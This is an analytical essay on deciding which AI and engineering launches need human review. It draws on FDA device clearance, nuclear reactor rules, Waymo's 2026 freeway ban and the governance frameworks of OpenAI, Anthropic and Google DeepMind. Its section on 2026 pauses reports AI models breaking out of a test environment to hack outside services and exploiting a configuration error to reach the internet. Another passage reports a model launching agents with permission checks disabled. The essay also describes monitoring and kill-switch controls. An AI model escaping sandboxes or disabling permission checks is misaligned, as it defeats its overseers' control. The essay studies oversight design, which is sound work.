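Take an invented company that carries out 20,000 reviews a year, of which 1%, or 200, involve something truly new. Its sorter, which might be a questionnaire or an AI model, catches 90% of the new cases and wrongly escalates 5% of the rest:

200 × 0.90 = 180 new cases escalated

19,800 × 0.05 = 990 routine cases escalated

The sorter therefore sends people 1,170 cases, of which 180 are new, and misses another 20 new cases. It is right about 95% of the time, but routine cases are so common that 85% of its escalations are false alarms. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to approve cases without checking them carefully.

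A stricter sorter, which escalates on weaker signs of novelty, requires more reviewers. If a reviewer can properly examine 200 cases a year, the original sorter requires six reviewers and the strict one in the table requires 21. The last column assumes that the company has only three reviewers, who pick 600 cases at random while the rest launch without review.

| Sorter | Cases sent to people | New cases among them | New cases missed | Missed with three reviewers |
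|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 70%, wrongly escalates 1% | 338 | 140 | 60 | 60 |
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly escalates 5% | 1,170 | 180 | 20 | 108 |
| Strict: catches 98%, wrongly escalates 20% | 4,156 | 196 | 4 | 172 |

Of the three sorters, the strict one works best if the company has enough reviewers, but worst if it has only three reviewers. The company could hold the unreviewed cases instead of launching them, but about 3,500 launches a year would then pile up, nearly all of them routine, and managers would soon want to loosen the sorter.

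A real company would not know that its sorter catches 90% of new cases, because it would not know which of the cleared cases were new. It can learn something about the sorter by having people review a random sample of the cleared cases. In the original example, a 2% sample of the 18,830 cleared cases has a 33% chance of including at least one of the 20 new ones. If the sorter had broken down and cleared all 200 new cases, a 2% sample would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. Random sampling is therefore likely to reveal a broken sorter but unlikely to catch a particular dangerous launch.

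### Forms, triggers and novelty detectors

The easiest method is to ask the product team, as Meta does with its questionnaire. The team knows what it has changed, but it may want a quick approval. Even an honest team can fail to recognize a first-of-kind case, because after a year of work on a feature its members may no longer find it unusual. Asking for facts that someone can check later, such as whether children will use the product, works better than asking whether the risks are new.

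Fixed triggers depend less on the team's opinion. A company might escalate any launch that reaches a new capability level, serves a new group of users, lets the model act for longer without supervision or gives it access to new systems. Such a list is easy to audit and hard to dispute just before a launch. But it misses any change its writers left out, and a team can avoid review by staying just under a threshold, for example by letting a model work alone for 29 days when the trigger is 30.

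Automatic novelty detection is meant to flag unfamiliar launches without a list of dangerous changes. In a simple version, software represents each launch as a set of numbers and measures the distance between a new launch and the most similar past one. If the distance exceeds a limit, a person reviews the case.

Suppose the software describes each deployment with 40 numbers between 0 and 1. The health chatbot that moves from city hospitals to villages differs from its predecessor in only two of them, because patients now use it alone and in another language. If each differs by the full 1, the distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. For a redesigned office assistant that differs from its predecessor by 0.5 in 12 minor features, the distance is √(12 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.7. The software would rate the redesign as more novel, although the chatbot is much more likely to need a human review. People could give the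 two important features more weight, but only if they knew in advance that those features matter.

More sophisticated detectors can also fail badly. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. Several kinds of model rated the house numbers as more probable than the photographs they were trained on, apparently because the house numbers were simpler images. A detector that relies on such ratings can classify a new kind of input as familiar because it is simple.

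Such software may be more useful after a launch, when it can look for changes in how people use a product. It could, for example, have measured the shift toward personal advice that preceded the GPT-4o update. But a shift that appears only after launch cannot inform the launch decision.

Giving any reviewer or engineer the right to escalate a case helps catch some of what forms and software miss, because a person can object to something the form doesn't cover. This fails if nobody outside the team hears about the launch, or if people who object are put under pressure, as Thiokol's engineers were before the Challenger disaster. A company can address the first problem by circulating a list of upcoming launches.

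Combining methods helps most when they use different information. A questionnaire and a novelty detector that both rely on the team's description will miss the same cases if that description is wrong.

### Medical devices and gradual change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices by their similarity to older ones since 1976. Makers of most moderate-risk devices apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

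A device with no predicate falls into the highest risk class by default, where the maker usually needs clinical trials to win approval. That requirement would be excessive for a simple but original device, so in 1997 Congress created a route called De Novo for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA examines the device on its own merits and decides what controls its type requires. Later makers can use it as a predicate. At first, companies could use this route only after applying for ordinary clearance and failing. Since 2012 they have been able to declare a device novel from the start.

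Clearance by similarity avoids much repeated testing, but it gives manufacturers a reason to find a similar earlier device (a predicate), and small differences can add up. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, went on sale without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data suggested that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the comparisons behind the implant back through 95 devices and more than five decades in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year, so one bad implant does not establish how often the process fails, but it shows how a chain of acceptable comparisons can lead to a device very different from the earliest ones.

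Suppose each update to an AI model raises some risk by 10%, and the company requires a full review if the risk rises by at least 25%. If the company compares each update with the previous version, it never holds a review, and after ten updates the risk is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times what it was. If it compares each update with the last version that people fully reviewed, the third update triggers a review, because 1.1³ ≈ 1.33.

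The FDA takes the second approach when a maker modifies its own device. In its guidance, the agency tells the maker to compare the modified device with the version it last cleared, so that minor changes cannot build up unnoticed between reviews. But risk can still drift upward over many reviews. If the reviewers of the AI model accept a 33% increase every third update because it seems tolerable compared with the last approved version, the risk reaches the same 2.6 times despite three reviews. To prevent that, the reviewers also need a limit that stays the same after each approval.

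### First-of-a-kind reactors

Under rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 2007, the developer of a reactor with novel safety features had to demonstrate that each feature worked, using analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination. The developer also had to show that the features did not interfere with each other, and to have enough data to check its computer models over the full range of conditions, including accidents. Engineers lacked such data when they used the Crater model to assess the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia. A reactor developer without enough data could build a prototype, and the NRC could require extra safety features or restrict the prototype's site and operating conditions while testing continued.

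The test program for the Westinghouse AP1000 reactor required some tests only at the first plant and others only at the first three. This settled in advance what the operators had to learn before the design counted as familiar. An AI company could likewise list the tests that only the first product of a kind has to pass.

Changes to existing reactors have been harder to classify. The NRC let an operator modify its plant without approval unless the operator itself determined that the change met one of several criteria, such as making a new type of accident possible. Southern California Edison used this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. Each new generator had nearly 400 more tubes than the old ones and lacked their central support. In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found that vibration had worn many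 others. Edison permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

San Onofre is good evidence that a replacement can look routine but behave differently. Human review might not have saved the plant, though, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow between the tubes, and the NRC's reviewers might have relied on the same calculations.

### Waymo's record and California's freeways

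On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways. Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

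People had argued about how to classify Waymo's expansion long before the ban. In January 2024 the company asked to extend its paid service to parts of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, using a type of request that staff of the state's Public Utilities Commission can approve after a technical check. Five local bodies protested, and several wanted a formal hearing. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), staff replied that the DMV had already approved the wider area, so the only issue left was whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met existing rules. The commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* later found no legal error in the staff's position.

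That approval also covered paid rides on freeways. At the time, Waymo had tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). Regulators thus approved a significant new setting through a process for changes that fit existing rules. But Waymo waited until November 2025 to offer public freeway rides, and the company says its cars had by then driven on California highways for years (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

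*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway work zones. The software had failed to recognize the zones or had prioritized avoiding other hazards. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on June 25.

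The new software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. Another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working.

Waymo has a reasonable case against the ban. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes it calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In May it said that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that pace, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one for every 36,000 trips through a construction zone.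 The ban may also put some riders in more dangerous cars. At the crash rates in the insurance institute's study, every million miles driven by humans instead of Waymo would mean almost three more crashes.

These figures are weak evidence about freeway work zones, though. Most of Waymo's miles were presumably on ordinary streets, since public freeway rides began only in November 2025. The 10,000 encounters include some on streets, while all 11 incidents were on freeways, so the freeway rate must be higher than one in 36,000. A crash rate also omits cases where a car enters a closed lane without crashing. Even on city streets, the advantage varies by place. The same study found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

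The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Waymo's cars run closely related software, so if one car mishandles a road closure, every car that passes can make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. The software also keeps changing, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua, so miles driven on an earlier version may not reflect how the current one performs.

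The DMV has the better argument about freeways, mainly because the problem returned after Waymo thought it had fixed it. The ban is also narrow, since Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets and can test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, so it can restrict part of a service without suspending all of it.

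People at Waymo recognized the new problem quickly in May, but only after cars had entered the work zones, and they accepted a fix that later failed. Federal investigators suspect a similar failure with school buses. Most of Waymo's violations for passing stopped buses came after the company deployed a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A repair to a first-of-kind product may therefore need as much scrutiny as the product did.

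California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a company to submit an updated safety case for certain changes to an approved service. For most vehicles, the company must also drive at least 25,000 test miles, half the number required for a first permit. That distance is enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a driver would average about 0.1 crashes in 25,000 miles. Even a car that crashed ten times as often would have about a 36% chance of finishing the test without a crash, so the safety case has to supply most of the evidence.

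### Updates to AI models

AI developers also judge new models partly by their predecessors. Anthropic assesses how each model changes the analysis in its latest risk report, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This avoids repeating a long analysis every few months, but the result can depend on which predecessor is chosen. In Anthropic's behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5. Anthropic published both comparisons, but a company that reported only one could make the same model look like an improvement or a regression.

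Some policies allow lighter testing for a model that is no more capable than the best existing ones, and the European Union has a lighter route for models similar to ones already assessed. This makes sense for dangers that grow with general ability, because if the strongest model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. But a weaker model can still be the first of its kind in another way, for example by being cheap enough to put in millions of toys. Developers also need to test a model to establish that it is weaker, and light tests may miss an unusual strength in one field.

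An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model could qualify by accumulating six months' worth of improvements from further training and better ways of drawing out its abilities, so a series of small updates would eventually trigger a full assessment even if no single update stood out.

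OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for some of its capability thresholds. Under its 2025 framework, it assesses whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. It measures the acceleration of AI research against 2024. Because these dates stay the same, the combined effect of ten modest improvements counts toward the threshold. OpenAI can still move the baseline by rewriting the framework, but outsiders can notice that more easily than a gradual change in what its staff consider normal.

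The same framework has a gap for risks that are both new and hard to measure. A danger gets a threshold only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can measure the relevant ability and that the danger could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangers that don't yet qualify can go on a research list, which at that time included a model's ability to perform differently in safety tests than in real use. As a result, the least understood risks are the least likely to trigger a review automatically, though this may be the best a company can do, since a threshold is hard to apply without a measurement.

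### First use inside the company

A model's first real users are usually the developer's own staff, often weeks before the public launch. A sorter that runs only before the launch would miss this first deployment, when the model may already have access to the company's code and computers. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring detected very rare cases in which the model started other AI agents with their permission checks switched off. OpenAI's 2025 framework placed some triggers earlier. It required safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model at its "High" level for cybersecurity, and safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level in any tracked field.

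Internal use is also a good opportunity to discover that a model is new in some way nobody had listed. The users are easy to reach, and the company can monitor the model and withdraw access without upsetting customers. But a developer's staff mostly write software and know how AI models fail. Six weeks of staff use without problems would be useful evidence about a coding assistant, but very little evidence about a chatbot for village patients, who may not know when to doubt its advice.

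## How companies write human decisions into their launch rules

Once an unusual launch reaches human reviewers, the company needs rules for who may stop it, who may approve it and what happens if they disagree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on severe risks that covers some of these points. All three policies leave the final decision to people, but they differ in how many people share it and in what someone who disagrees can do.

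### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the roles in the most detail. Software first tests each covered model. Staff then compare the scores with levels they chose in advance and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. Even if the scores stay below those levels, the group may order an expert deep dive instead of accepting the result. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards.

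At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so the group can't block a launch by failing to meet. But its members owe their seats to the chief executive they are supposed to warn.

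The safety committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allow it. The terms on which Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 gave the committee this authority.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave launch decisions to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. After staff wrote a report on a model's abilities, the two decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to launch it. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If both had to agree, each had a veto, but the policy didn't say how to resolve a disagreement. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer that month, so the second decision-maker also had a large stake in Anthropic's success.

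The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for any model that reaches one of its capability thresholds. The company releases the model only after the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The previous version named three internal councils that might serve as that body. Outsiders can see the standard but can't tell which person would be accountable for a bad decision.

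| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (October 2024) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, using tests with alert levels |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the reports | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body |
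| Who can veto | Chief executive, board | The two officers, board | The governance body |
| Who can waive | Nobody by name, but the chief executive can reject the group's advice | Nobody by name, but the two officers judge the safeguards | Nobody by name, but the body judges the safety case |
| Evidence they must see | Capabilities Report and, above a threshold, Safeguards Report | Similar reports | Safety case for each threshold reached |
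| Record of dissent | The group's decision and reasons | Feedback goes to the board with the decision | No public procedure |
| Who can overrule | Board | Board | Not named |

The row on waivers is the least reassuring. OpenAI promises not to release a model at its "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the chief executive decides the safeguards meet that standard after the advisory group has found that they don't, OpenAI would release the model without formally waiving the rule. The company would have a record of the group's reasoning, but the framework does not require the chief executive to answer it point by point.

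In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its rules by dropping a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not ensure adequate safeguards in advance. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a distinction between what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. An April revision added that the company could pause development whenever it saw fit, regardless of what the policy required. These changes moved Anthropic from a fixed rule toward case-by-case judgment, with more public disclosure to compensate. The company can now respond sensibly to an ambiguous test more easily, but worried employees no longer have a fixed rule to point to.

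### Which launches the rules cover

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. Publishing an existing model's weights, letting customers retrain it or adding a major feature can bring it back for review. If staff can't agree whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides. These are good provisions for first-of-kind deployments because a familiar model can become dangerous in a new setting.

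But the thresholds cover only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI published the framework on April 15, 2025, and nine days later began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Because the thresholds didn't cover sycophancy, the framework did not require the Safety Advisory Group to review that launch, and it gave no formal standing to the expert testers who felt uneasy.

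OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the older document. A chatbot that gives slightly harmful advice to millions of people would probably still fall outside that definition, because the harm comes from many separate conversations. The newer document refers readers to the older one for launch governance.

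In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews at each stage of a model's life. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass one review before staff can use it outside the research environment and another before its public release. In the first, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. In the second, it examines the alerts from staff use, which were not available at the first review.

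Anthropic has also begun to review models' alignment before giving its employees wide access to them. The first such review, of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, lasted 24 hours. That is enough time to run thousands of automated sessions, but it leaves experts little time to notice a fault that no test covers.

### When a competitor launches first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

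The reasoning is that strict safeguards protect few people if an attacker can use another model. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop 50% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's stop 95%. Most of the people OpenAI turns away could go to the competitor. But if OpenAI only had to stay more protective than the competitor, it could drop to 51%. The real limit is therefore OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk.

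A competitor's release can also influence a launch without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, and nobody has to announce that it did. A chief executive who wanted to match a competitor could describe the decision as an ordinary assessment of safeguards, and the public would not learn that the standard had changed.

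Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them. All three companies could therefore relax their standards because of a fourth company that had never accepted any.

Some of the people who hold these powers have asked for help in using them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories included Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose two roles controlled launches under the 2024 policy. If even they want an outside mechanism, a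 company's formal right to stop is probably hard to use while its competitors keep going.

### Safety cases in a launch review

In a safety case, the developer has to argue what the test scores show as a whole, instead of giving the decision-maker a list of scores to interpret. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which assesses one system, from a company's safety framework, which is a policy for the whole organization. Developers can use a safety case to decide whether to deploy the system. Writing the argument out also makes its weak points easier for other people to find.

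A safety case begins with a claim, such as "criminals cannot use this model to carry out a major cyberattack". The developer breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's framework lists three smaller claims that could support this example: the model refuses to help even when users try to trick it, monitors catch the users who get past the refusals, and only trustworthy people have access to the most dangerous abilities.

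Reviewers then have to ask how the claims depend on each other. If refusals stop 95% of 1,000 serious attempts and monitors catch 90% of the remaining 50, 5 succeed. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the model may also fool the monitor. If the monitor catches only half of those 50 disguised requests, 25 succeed, even though each safeguard performs as its separate test suggested. An automated reviewer could do this arithmetic, but a person who knows how attackers work may be the one to question whether the safeguards are independent.

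A safety case can also be treated as a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the officials who accepted the document had not noticed. Requiring a safety case therefore helps only if the person who approves it reads it critically and can send it back.

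OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It was still working on a framework for doing this. The requirement would put the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue, whereas at Thiokol it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop.

### Stops that people ordered in 2026

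In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. On August 7, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

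OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, but did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

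It is debatable whether a rule required this. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rating was preliminary in August, and OpenAI did not confirm it until September 1. Some Astra training continued in environments that met new security requirements, though a strict reader could argue that all of it should have stopped. OpenAI could answer that it had now specified the safeguards, which is all the rule requires before work resumes. The framework does not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree that the safeguards are good enough.

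Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, justified the pause with a general promise rather than the halt rule. He recalled that the company had promised to act if capabilities seemed to be "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the day of the August post that a rewrite was under way. The post promised a revision but contained no new text, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later.

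One rule in the August post was much more precise. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers.

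A second pause followed a month later. OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The 30-minute rule covered only the activity that had triggered the alert. People decided to extend the pause to other models for eleven days, which was reasonable because the same error might have affected those models too. OpenAI has since automated the first part of this response, so the system pauses the work if a model reaches the internet. A program called Control Room can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops.

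Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. In mid-August, the company had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic therefore seems to have paused by choice rather than because its policy required it.

The clearest case of discretion is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and wrote that no incident had prompted it. The April revision of Anthropic's policy had already left such pauses to the company's judgment.

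These episodes are good evidence that people will sometimes stop valuable work, but weaker evidence about launches, because delaying a training run does not break a promise to waiting customers. However, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Three of the four stops also followed a serious incident or a detected breach. The exception was the November delay, and pausing is easier for a company when its main competitor has recently paused twice.

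Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. Adler is right that nobody can rely on a pause that depends on an executive's mood, but rules written in June would probably not have covered the configuration error in September. The strongest arrangement would let a company stop for unforeseen reasons and set in advance what it must show before it resumes.

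### How NASA handles dissent

NASA's flight readiness review is a more developed version of the same decision. For a shuttle mission, each contractor and project first reviewed its own part of the vehicle. Senior managers then met about two weeks before launch to hear the unresolved problems and ask each organization whether it was ready. The responsible managers signed a certificate of flight readiness. A smaller management team met just before launch to consider anything new.

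Both Challenger and Columbia flew after reviews of this kind. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended that only an independent technical authority be able to waive technical requirements. This authority would get its funding from outside the shuttle program and have no responsibility for the program's schedule or costs. NASA adopted a version of this in which engineering and safety officials work with the program but also report through their own chain of command.

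NASA's project management rules also let someone who disagrees with a decision either accept it or file a formal dissent. If they dissent, both sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their different positions and their reasons. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. If there is no time to write it, they can present the disagreement in person and complete the document afterward. The manager's answer goes to the dissenter and into the project's records. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal, if necessary all the way to NASA's administrator.

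Under this procedure, Lawrence Mulloy could not have treated the dispute on the evening before Challenger's launch as settled at his level, because somebody two levels up would have received notice of it. But the procedure would have helped only if Roger Boisjoly or a colleague had been willing to file a dissent against their own executives, and a contractor's employee may be less willing to do that than a NASA engineer.

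NASA tested the new arrangements in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. Bryan O'Connor, its safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both said they were "no-go" because foam might come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely. One safe flight does not prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly, but everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk.

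In February 2009, NASA met for nearly 14 hours to review a shuttle launch. A small piece of a fuel valve had broken off on an earlier flight, and engineers could not agree how much damage a similar piece might do. NASA decided that it was not ready to launch. The delay gave engineers time to run more tests and find a better way to inspect the valves, and the shuttle launched in mid-March.

OpenAI's framework has fewer protections for someone who disagrees. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. They can also report possible violations or problems with how the company applies the framework, which OpenAI promises to investigate. But a tester who thinks the chief executive has misjudged a risk may not be alleging a violation, and the framework does not require anyone to answer the objection before the launch. It also does not require the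 advisory group to record a minority view when its chair settles a disagreement.

### Phrases that leave the decision open

Meta says that people still handle "novel and complex issues" in its Risk Review. If "and" means that an issue must be both, a product team in a hurry could honestly conclude that moving a health chatbot from city hospitals to villages doesn't qualify, because the move is new but not very complex. "Novel or complex" would cover it, but would also send people many complicated, routine cases.

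A company can test whether such a phrase works as a rule. It could ask two experienced reviewers to go through the same 40 past launches separately and mark the ones that were novel. Suppose each marks 10, but only 4 are the same. They agree on those 4 and on the 24 that neither marked, or 70% of the total. Two people who each marked a quarter of the launches at random would agree on

(0.25 × 0.25) + (0.75 × 0.75) = 62.5%

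so the reviewers have done little better than chance. The company could then replace "novel" with facts that they can check, such as a new group of users, or add examples of launches that count.

OpenAI's frameworks contain many similar phrases that leave room for judgment. Staff make a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The advisory group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The board may reverse a decision "where necessary". Some of this freedom is unavoidable, since a rule that tied the verdict to a single score would fail whenever the test was faulty. But while uncertainty stops the work under the 30-minute rule for alerts, the framework lets the chief executive decide either way when people can't agree about a launch.

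A bad waiver is usually worse than a bad veto, so drafters should spend most of their effort on the wording of rules that allow launches. A vague word such as "sufficiently" in one of those rules matters more than a vague phrase such as "serious concern" in a rule for stopping launches.

### A model clause

A company could put the main protections into a short clause like this one:

1. A reviewer outside the product team decides whether a launch is new. It is new if it adds an ability, a use, a group of users or a setting that the last fully reviewed version did not have. If in doubt, the reviewer treats it as new.
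2. The chief executive and the safety officer must both approve, in writing, any launch that is new or that the company cannot undo. Reviewers record their own views before they see the automated verdict.
3. Any reviewer may hold any launch for ten working days by naming a specific worry and a way to investigate it. A longer hold needs evidence.
4. Nobody may launch over a failed blocking test or an open hold. Only new evidence can clear it, and someone outside the launch team must accept that evidence. A deadline or a competitor's launch is not evidence.
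5. The company answers every objection in writing before the launch. An objector may appeal to the board's safety committee, which can stop a launch but cannot order one.
6. Only the board can change this clause, and a change applies only to later launches.

The first part takes the classification away from the team that wants to launch. It also compares the product with the last version that people fully reviewed, so that a series of small updates can't go unreviewed. The list of four changes will miss some cases, such as the translation update released just before an election, so the third part applies to every launch, not only to new ones. That works only if reviewers can see what the company is about to release.

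Requiring two approvals gives the safety officer a veto but doesn't make the officer independent, so the board should appoint the officer and set their pay. Asking reviewers to write down their views before they see the automated analysis is an easy way to protect against automation bias. This is practical for a few dozen major launches, but not for 20,000 routine changes a year.

The ten-day hold is for people like the GPT-4o testers. One of them could have said that the change in tone was worrying and proposed comparing the new model's answers to personal questions with the old model's. Suppose reviewers hold 10 of a company's 40 launches in a year, and one of the 10 has a fault. The holds add up to 100 working days of delay, and whether catching the fault justifies that delay depends on how much harm it could have done. Reviewers need evidence to extend a hold past ten days, so they can't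 block a product forever on a feeling.

Part four, the one-way rule, applies only to tests that the company has chosen in advance as blocking, because otherwise every noisy result would stop a launch. An exception could let an urgent repair go out at once if it changes nothing else. The repair would still need a review within two days, since a hurried repair can fail, as Waymo's did.

The fifth part borrows from NASA. Having to answer in writing makes the decision-maker engage with the objection, and the written answer gives the company something to learn from if the launch goes wrong. The committee can overrule a decision to launch but not a decision to wait, because directors who rarely see a model are poorly placed to overrule the people who want to wait. An appeal is useful only if it is heard before the launch, so the committee has to meet quickly.

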